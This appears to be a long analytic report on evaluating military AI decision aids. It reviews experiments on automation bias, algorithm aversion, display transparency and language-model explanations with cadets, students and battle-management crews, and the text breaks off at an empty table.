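Independence is also doubtful when a few people make many decisions each, since an officer with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. If five officers make twelve decisions each and ρ is 0.2, the 60 decisions count as about 19 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 15 per cent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a record with no errors, so they have to take it from earlier trials or assume a value.

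Human trials are a poor way to prove that serious mistakes are very rare. They are much better at measuring common behaviour, such as how often operators overrule good advice, because every correct recommendation adds an observation.

### Practical limits

Qualified operators are scarce. Suppose the benefit of an AI system varies between officers with a standard deviation of 15 points. With four officers, the size of the Brazilian pilot, the average benefit would be uncertain by about 24 points either way, so even a large gain could be chance. With sixteen, the margin would be 8 points. Students are easier to find but may not know enough to catch the errors an experienced planner would. Officers who have seen a packet and its seeded errors can't take the same test again and may tell their colleagues about it.

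Short trials also miss changes in how operators use a tool over time. On the first day, operators may be slow because the tool is new, or careful because they are suspicious of it. After three months of good advice, they may hardly check it. Repeating the seeded-error test some months after fielding, in an exercise and never in live operations, would show whether operators have become less careful.

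Classified data limits who may take part in a test, score the results or read them. Testers can use synthetic packets, as MA-Bench did, but operators may rely on the system differently when the material is less familiar or the stakes are not real. Withholding test material from the system's developers is useful, however. Manual 5000.101 requires test organisations to do this with their independent test data, and the same precaution makes sense for scenarios and seeded errors.

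Developers who attend a trial can unintentionally improve the results, for example by explaining a confusing screen or restarting a stalled program. The Pentagon's framework requires assessing training with representative operators rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. Developers have to attend trials that are also development work, such as the US Air Force's sprints with battle-management crews. Testers can log each time a developer steps in and report how many tasks operators finished without help.

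Deadlines may be the hardest limit in 2026. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements that are not in statute (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). The strategy also calls for metrics of each new capability's effect on the mission, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report from GAO, Congress's audit office. An uplift study would supply those metrics, but it would be difficult to recruit and train officers, run two sessions and score the briefs in a month. There is also less independent oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that, after workforce cuts in 2025, the remaining staff of the Pentagon's operational test office had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

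Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established where it fails, and then bypass it. They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations can make operators too deferential. Either could happen, so a force needs to observe how much operators rely on the system to know which does.

Before a new model arrives, a test organisation could have matched packets, trained scorers and a roster of cleared officers ready, so that only the sessions and the scoring must fit into the 30 days. The seeded errors would need updating, since a new model makes different mistakes. Reusing an earlier group's scores as the no-AI baseline would save more time, but the comparison would be valid only if the new officers had similar experience and worked under the same conditions.

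## Experiments on when people follow AI advice

Measuring how often people follow bad advice requires giving them some, and a few teams have done this with military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults from the general public had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The survey ran in 2022 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States, and a journal published the study in 2024. Horowitz, Kahn and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, later gave the same test to cadets there.

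### How the aircraft test works

Participants first learned to sort aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They then practised on five images with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

The test had ten images, five easier and five harder. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft, and could see only part of it. In the harder images, one of the three features was completely out of view.

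After each answer, participants received a message with a second opinion, "friendly" or "enemy", from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message also described the teammate as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Two kinds of teammate, two descriptions, and right or wrong advice make eight conditions. In each, participants saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In a ninth condition, participants were told that the team was out of reach, and their first answer was final.

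Suppose a participant identifies an aircraft as friendly, then changes the answer after a well-tested AI classifies it as an enemy. The change shows automation bias if the aircraft was friendly, but corrects a mistake if it was an enemy.

The researchers varied each element independently, so a teammate described as having "extensive testing" was wrong about as often as one without it.

Participants identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly on average, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Many therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

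### Experience with AI and willingness to switch

People changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. About half of the recommendations would have agreed with their first answer, so they may have changed it in as many as 46 per cent of disagreements. They switched more often on harder images, and less often if they had done well in practice. With AI advice, people who had got every practice image wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got them all right.

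Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They combined questions about knowledge, familiarity and use into an index. People at the bottom switched after 20 per cent of AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. On their account, novices are wary of AI, people with some experience rely on it too much, and the most experienced rely on it about as much as they should.

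The switching rates alone don't establish this, because they include both corrected mistakes and new ones. The most experienced people also switched even less than the novices, whom Horowitz and Kahn call averse. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of people who had scored below 60 per cent in practice. It counts only switches to the AI's answer that corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people with the least AI experience, about half of these switches were corrections, roughly what they would achieve by switching blindly, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most experience.

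Experience may therefore help people judge which advice to take. But few participants were experts. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey also did not assign anyone to gain experience, so people who knew more about AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

People with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the rest. If operators react the same way, announcing that a system has passed its tests will mostly influence those already inclined to trust it.

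### West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the test at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The study measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only on the easier images, because participants could check the AI's advice on these images against the guide.

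| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups failed to follow correct advice almost equally often.

The cadets' average score for AI knowledge was almost twice the public's. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while in the public group many more agreed than disagreed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain their better judgement, but say they cannot prove it.

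Their regression gives little support to the AI part of that explanation. The gap between cadets and the public remained after they adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these factors significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The gap could still be due to military training in general, West Point's selection of its students, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became commonplace.

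The cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from teammates described as well tested, compared with 4.6 per cent from those described as still in testing. These figures combine AI and human teammates. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made almost no difference (6.5 per cent for AI and 6.1 per cent for humans). In the comparison group from the public, neither the description of the testing nor the source of the advice had a significant effect.

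Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that expectations of a system match its real accuracy. The response was sensible given the description the cadets received, but that description had no connection with the accuracy of the advice, so their confidence was not justified in that sense. The result shows that a claim about testing can change how much future officers rely on advice, which is a reason to make sure such claims are true.

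The exact switching rates are uncertain. A summary table in the same paper gives the cadets' rate as 14 per cent, while the text gives 6.5 per cent, and the paper does not explain the difference. The two figures for the public, 23 and 11.6 per cent, differ by a similar factor, so the comparison between the groups is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

### What the percentages are shares of

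The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials in the analysis, including those in which the AI was right. The advice was wrong in about half the trials, so someone who followed every wrong recommendation would have scored only about 50 per cent.

A commander would want to know how often people follow the system when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues' regression measures this more directly because it covers only trials with wrong AI advice. It predicts that cadets would follow the advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). Both rates are about double the published shares, but cadets still follow wrong advice less often than the public.

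The 44.4 per cent for aversion is still a share of all trials, so it should not be compared with the 8.3 per cent. If half the advice was right, cadets failed to follow correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89 per cent. Changing both denominators therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, with aversion apparently eleven times as common as bias.

However, most of that apparent aversion may come from how the trials were counted. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, and say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the analysis has 516 trials, which looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easier images each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the AI would have contradicted the cadet in roughly half of them, or 262. The analysis therefore seems to include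 trials in which the cadet gave the right answer, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer, which the definition counts as rejecting right advice.

A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. If half the advice was right and cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice, the 516 trials would divide as follows.

| | AI right (258 trials) | AI wrong (258 trials) |
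|---|---|---|
| Cadet's first answer right | 199: they agree | 199: 20 switch to the wrong answer |
| Cadet's first answer wrong | 59: 29 switch to the right answer, 30 do not | 59: they agree |

Only 30 of the 229 cases of aversion would be real refusals of a correction, which is one and a half times the number of automation bias errors rather than eleven times. The rates would still differ considerably, because cadets would have refused about half of the good corrections and accepted about a tenth of the bad ones.

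On this estimate, the advice corrected 29 of the cadets' answers and made 20 right answers wrong, which would raise their accuracy only slightly, from 77 to about 79 per cent. A small gain is unsurprising when the adviser is right only half the time, and a real system should do much better.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If 275 of the recommendations were right instead of 258, the number of real refusals would fall from 30 to 17, which is fewer than the number of automation bias errors. Applied to the public, the method implies that people accept bad corrections more readily than good ones. This result is odd, so practice scores are probably a poor guide to that group's first answers. A count of the trials in which the AI and the participant disagreed would resolve the uncertainty.

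Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. "Algorithm aversion" is also a doubtful name for the cadets' reluctance to switch answers, since they were about as reluctant when the advice came from a human analyst. There is fairly secure evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than the public does, but not that both groups are equally averse to right advice.

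### From cadets to operators in war

The cadets' better performance may partly reflect greater skill at the task. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the matched members of the public. Someone who can see that the wing tip is wrong for an enemy aircraft has a reason to reject bad advice that someone guessing lacks. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because a score on five images is a crude measure of skill.

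Operators often use a system because it can detect things they can't. The harder images, in which a feature was completely hidden, were closer to that situation, but Kahn and colleagues had to leave them out of the accuracy analysis because participants could not check the advice. The 8.3 per cent therefore describes people who could have found the right answer by looking carefully. It may well be too low for an operator who can't check what the system reports is behind a hill.

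Cadets also faced no consequences for wrong answers. They earned 0.1 per cent of their course points just for completing the test, which took a median of 12 minutes. An operator who fears killing civilians might check more carefully, or might reject sound advice out of caution. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

It also did not measure errors of omission. Someone always had to classify an aircraft, so no participant could miss one just because the system had failed to raise an alarm.

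The cadets' training is also "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz told Defense One. The article's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the result, because the researchers compared two existing groups and trained neither. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI errors, then testing everyone, would show whether training works.

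Defense One also describes the adviser as a chatbot, but the adviser gave a one-word verdict without reasons, and participants could not question it. A language model can produce a long argument for a wrong recommendation, though its output can also include the fact that reveals the mistake. As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to have measured how often serving personnel follow right and wrong advice from a language model.

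The task was also a choice between two options, unlike most planning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Frame and colleagues on decision aids for planning intelligence-gathering routes, which is closer to what military staff do. A planner using such an aid might accept part of a suggested route and change the rest, so counting switches would miss much of the aid's influence.

### Approving strikes and deciding whether to shoot

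Two other experiments used tasks closer to combat. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested military personnel on a replica of a targeting system in real use. Its two experiments had 2,015 Israeli participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

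The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. Both terms mean something different here than in the aircraft test, where each aircraft had a true identity and researchers could say whether a participant should have taken the advice. Whether to approve a strike that may kill civilians is a matter of judgement, and a participant who declines may be right. The result shows that personnel gave the machine less credence than they gave a person, but not that they gave it too little or that they scrutinised the human officers' information enough.

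This study casts doubt on the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a system because it is a computer. It is the strongest evidence on that point because it had more than eight times as many participants as the West Point study and used a more realistic display, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. Its result also differs from that of the West Point study, where the source of the advice barely mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that approving a strike feels more serious than labelling a picture.

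In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The cadet steered a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. The rules of engagement allowed cadets to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent. For example, a man aiming a rifle was a legitimate target, but a man holding a camera was not.

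Some clips had labels on the objects, in the style of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong; a phone might be labelled as a gun, for example. Unlike in the aircraft test, the cadets did not answer before seeing the AI's output, so the researchers compared decisions on otherwise identical clips with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

The labels made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyesight enough to ignore them. That would fit the aircraft experiment, in which people switched less when the image was easier or their practice score was higher. If they are right, a labelling tool adds little where a soldier can see the object clearly, and tests of such tools should concentrate on poor light, long range and cluttered scenes.

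However, the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, or about 324 for each type of label if the clips were evenly divided. If cadets were wrong 10 per cent of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five percentage points between two types of label. That is about the size of the difference between the West Point cadets and the public in following wrong advice.

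### What senior officers say they trust

The officers who decide how a force will use AI are mostly older than cadets and have more command experience. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a description to measure how much each affects people's opinions.

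Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary. They rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions differed in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The table shows some of the average effects on trust, with the scale converted to 0–1.

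| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had it made a significant difference. Officers were fairly consistent, giving matching answers 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario.

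The size of each effect depends on the range that Lushenko chose. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but they ranged from almost none to well over a hundred, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. The two effects might have been closer in size with a less extreme range of deaths or a very inaccurate system.

The officers also knew from the descriptions how many civilians had died and how far the technology had contributed to the mission, which an operator would learn only after acting on its advice. Precision, autonomy and regulation are more useful predictors of trust in practice, because an officer can know about them in advance.

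The study's scenario was about a battlefield technology in general, and the officers never received a recommendation from it. Lushenko nevertheless presents the study as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, and argues that the results probably apply at lower levels too. The survey measured trust, not reliance, so it cannot show how often an officer would accept a system's recommendations, even the officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

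## Experiments that change what the operator sees

The most direct way to test whether the interface matters is to change the display while keeping the system and its data the same. The US Navy did roughly this in the 1990s in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which it began after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### The Navy's display for ship crews

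The programme concentrated on a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together how to respond to approaching aircraft. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that such officers mostly work by recognition. In 87 per cent of the exchanges they used to assess a situation, they matched events to something they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain what was happening.

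Officers using the existing equipment had to remember a lot of numbers. In baseline tests, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 (a track is an aircraft or vessel that the ship's sensors are following). They also forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

The prototype display presented the ship's existing data differently. One panel plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so officers could see a descent instead of having to remember it. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline, with the best moment for each. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming it carried a weapon, which a friendly aircraft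 could check. The software ranked the tracks and offered a threat assessment, but the designers left the decisions to the officers.

Eight expert teams tested the prototype in a simulator. Each played four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with only their usual displays and two with the prototype added, in an order that varied between teams. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through. There was no difference late in a scenario, when the threats may have become obvious. They also took defensive action against imminent threats more reliably and exchanged less sensor data by voice. They did not warn more tracks or illuminate more of them with radar.

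This is good evidence that presentation matters even to experienced crews, because each team served as its own comparison. But the teams received all the panels at once, so the experiment could not show which of them helped, or whether the display would prevent another Vincennes. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the results do not include a count of such attacks, and quicker defensive action helps only if the crew has identified the aircraft correctly. Two years later the same researchers wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users.

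### How much of its reasoning an aid should show

Later experiments varied how much an aid reveals about its advice, which researchers call its transparency. Many used a three-level model. At the lowest level, the display shows the aid's goals and what it proposes. The next level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three displays with people who directed uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage. The third also listed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Participants completed eight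 missions with each display, and in three of the eight Plan A was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates at which participants accepted and rejected the advice. Because there were only two plans, the formula for team accuracy converts these rates into the share of correct decisions, shown in the last column.

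| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The agent's advice was equally accurate with every display (62.5 per cent), so the gain of about 18 percentage points came from the display. A more accurate agent might not have produced as large a gain. If people with the basic display had still accepted only 76 per cent of right advice, a perfect agent would have brought them to 76 per cent, though they would probably have learned to accept more. Decision time and workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

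The conditions favoured transparency. The supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and participants received intelligence messages that could reveal the agent's mistakes. A real system that misreads a report will probably also give a mistaken explanation. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations per display.

More information does not always help. In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people accepted wrong advice less often when the agent gave its reasons, but the benefit disappeared when it also gave the time of each report. In another experiment, where people chose routes for soldiers, they used more fuel when the display added predictions to the reasoning. Bond and Glenister found that greater transparency overwhelmed participants in a fishing task without improving their performance.

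### The Australian experiments

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments that put transparency to a harder test, because the explanation itself can be wrong. As in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They compare travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery, weighted by their importance to the mission. Rain, traffic and other conditions along the route change these figures, and the aid sometimes overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect.

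With low transparency, the display shows how much weight the aid gives each factor. With high transparency, it also shows bar charts of the aid's calculations, with a symbol for each condition the aid took into account. If the aid overlooked the rain, for example, the chart has no rain symbol.

The team reported results from this task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 study also tested displayed confidence. The table compares high with low transparency.

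| Experiment | Participants | Aid's accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 131 students | 75% | More | No change | Faster | Lower |
| 2025, first | 73 students | 80% | No change | No change | No change | Not compared |
| 2025, second | 88 students | 80% | More | No change | Faster | No change |
| Six experiments pooled | Mostly students | Varied | More | No change | Faster | Lower |

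The finding that people did not reject more wrong advice is easy to miss, because the papers conclude that transparency makes the use of automation more accurate. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, or d′, which compares how often people accept right and wrong advice:

d′ = z(a) − z(1 − r)

Here a is again the share of right advice accepted, r is the share of wrong advice rejected, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If r stays at 0.70 while a rises from 0.80 to 0.90, sensitivity rises from 1.37 to 1.81, although people catch no more errors than before. They also agree with the aid more often overall, as Tatasciore and colleagues found in the pooled results.

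One likely reason is that a clear chart makes good advice quick to confirm, while an error may appear only as a missing symbol. The operator has to compare the chart with the map to notice the error. An officer checking an AI's draft brief for omissions has the same difficulty.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. People may have examined the charts more closely when they expected mistakes. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

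The 2025 experiments also let participants choose the level of transparency for each mission. They chose the fuller display on only about 40 per cent of missions, and 21 of the 88 people in the second experiment never chose it. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. A system that shows its reasoning only on request depends on operators recognising when they need it.

Except for the Navy's crews, these experiments provide little evidence about experienced military operators. Students had two or three hours to learn and perform an artificial task, usually without other tasks to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency does not appear to offset the harm from severe time pressure or a second task, both of which are common in a headquarters.

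### Explanations from language models

Showing an aid's reasoning is one of four common ways to help operators judge its advice. Researchers have tested some of these methods with language models much more thoroughly than others.

| Design choice | How it could help | How it could fail | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the advice | The operator can find the faulty step | A fluent argument persuades whether or not it is right | Direct tests, including one from 2026 |
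| Show confidence | The operator checks doubtful advice more carefully | The operator rejects all doubtful advice, or the model is overconfident | Laboratory tests on civilian tasks |
| Make the operator answer first | The operator forms an independent view | It takes longer, and the operator may cling to the first answer | Indirect, from tests that withhold the model's answer |
| Offer several options | The operator compares plans instead of approving one | The options share a flaw, or the operator takes the top one | Mostly carried over from older automation |

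The aids in the vehicle experiments followed a script, and their charts displayed the actual calculation, including its mistakes. But a language model's explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited secondary-school graduates online and showed each one eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

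There were five displays, with 25 people assigned to each. The rejection rates below follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 42% | 58% |
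| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Showing people the full reasoning or a one-sided argument made them more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. People rejected noticeably more wrong answers only when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

That conclusion is stronger than these figures support. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of around 14 percentage points between two rejection rates. The gap between the two-sided display and the answer alone is 6 points. The two-sided display also had the same overall accuracy as the full reasoning. If a larger trial confirmed the pattern, the two-sided display would still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting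 a right one. The idea resembles the Navy's evidence panel, which nobody tested separately either.

The type of explanation may matter less than whether the operator can check it. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for verifying answers about research papers, cites an experiment in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This favours a draft brief that links each claim to a paragraph in the packet over one that only argues for its conclusions. The officer still needs time to open the links, and they don't show what the draft left out.

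Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did the vehicle task with no charts, with charts of the final scores, or with charts that also showed how the aid had calculated the scores. The fuller charts raised trust to 2.57 out of 5, from 2.14 with the simpler ones, but people did not choose the right vehicle significantly more often. They decided faster, in 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9, and reported less workload. A force might reasonably want the fuller charts for those benefits, but should not take the higher trust as a sign of better decisions.

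### Displayed confidence

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent. Overall, they did no better than the other students. They rejected more advice when the aid's confidence was lower, but this included right advice as well as wrong.

Such a signal is hard to use because even the "somewhat confident" advice is right 60 per cent of the time. With only two vehicles to choose from, an operator who rejected all of that advice would be right only 40 per cent of the time on those missions. To gain from the signal, an operator has to use it as a prompt to check the advice, and check well enough to do better than simply accepting it.

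McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft had a better result. The 2024 paper attributes this partly to the fact that low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well simply by rejecting it. Some reported doing so, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right. Confidence displays are therefore most useful when low-confidence advice is probably wrong, which will seldom be the case with a reasonably good system.

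A language model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. Palod and colleagues cite research that found models often overconfident, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge, which are common in staff work. *PaperTrail* cites laboratory studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance and highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors. But in another study it cites, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance without reliably improving people's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and often made them slower. Before displaying confidence to operators, a force should use its own tasks to check how often the model is right at each stated confidence level.

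### Answering first

Requiring officers to write down their own view before they see the AI's is easy to introduce, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. No public experiment on a military task appears to have assigned some operators to answer first and others to see the advice first. In the aircraft identification test, everyone answered first, so the results cannot show what difference the procedure made.

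The closest evidence comes from studies that withhold the answer altogether. *PaperTrail* reports that removing direct answers from a language model's output reduced overreliance, but again often took users longer and did not reliably improve their overall judgement. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students were slightly better at judging whether the charts were accurate when the aid made no recommendation (94 per cent against 93), which suggests they looked at the charts a little more carefully. But they chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent, compared with 89 per cent with a recommendation).

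Answering first differs from both because the operator still receives the advice afterwards. It could therefore combine closer scrutiny with the benefit of a recommendation, though nobody has shown this in staff work.

The procedure seems most promising for catching omissions in a draft brief. It would take up a small part of a week-long mission analysis, but could take too long for a crew with seconds to respond to an aircraft.

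### Several options instead of one

Gegoff and colleagues' result also bears on whether a system should present options without recommending one. Their students always had two vehicles to compare. The aid's recommendation, when shown, marked one of them and was right 82.5 per cent of the time. Students were more accurate with the recommendation than without it, and more accurate than the aid itself. They were also slower without the recommendation (17.4 seconds against 16.1).

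This counts against the view that a system should only present the options and leave the ranking to people. However, the aid was fairly accurate and the options were simple. A recommendation might do more harm if the aid were less accurate or if the plans' merits depended on the commander's priorities. The experiment also did not compare offering one option with offering several, because participants in every condition knew about both vehicles. Neither did Mercado and colleagues' experiment, in which the agent always offered a second plan.

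Designers of planning software often assume that showing several options is better than showing one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system that compares candidate plans by their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, then recommends the best. The paper calls for a clear justification of each predicted outcome, including the phase of the operation in which a plan's advantages or weaknesses appear.

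Such a display would help a commander notice that one plan wins quickly but loses more troops. It would not reveal an error common to all the plans, such as treating a closed port as open. The commander may even mistake three plans that depend on that port for agreement between separate sources. To test the design, researchers could give some staffs one plan and others three, put the same false assumption in every plan, and count how many staffs in each group notice it.

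## Field experiments with battle-management crews

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with working crews in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Developers watch the crews plan without AI, build a tool for one part of the job and then let the crews try it. The sprints are closer to real work than an experiment with students, but the task, the tools and the crews change from one sprint to the next.

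The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team leads the sprints at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The 805th Combat Training Squadron provides the scenarios, and the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, studies the operators. The Air Force has announced results in press releases and interviews with the officers in charge. No technical report appears to be public as of December 2026.

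### April 2025: deciding what a crew can do

In the first sprint, four companies and a military coding team worked with US and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to recommend actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, in response to something the crew had found, and check that each action was possible, permissible and desirable. The official account is *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Developers could present the recommendations however they liked, so if one tool did better than another, the reason could have been the software or its interface.

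Crews first played a combat scenario with only their existing equipment, then a similar one with the prototypes. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time, said that average decision time fell seven-fold when crews had the prototypes. He also said that the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

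The first of these figures describes people using the software, while the others describe the software's own output. If "on par" means that the same share of answers was wrong, three times as many valid solutions also means three times as many invalid ones. For example, if a crew alone produced eight valid solutions and two invalid ones, the software would give it 24 valid and six invalid.

The crews had also practised by the time they used the tools, and had helped to refine them. The organisers could not have reversed the order, because the developers built the tools after watching the crews. But a final session without AI would have shown how much the crews had improved through practice. Practice probably does not explain all of the seven-fold change.

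### July 2025: matching weapons to targets

Six companies and a military team took part in the second sprint, which focused on choosing the best available weapon system for a target. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is the official account. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the cross-functional team, gave reporters a more cautious account in September, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

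| | Official account | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
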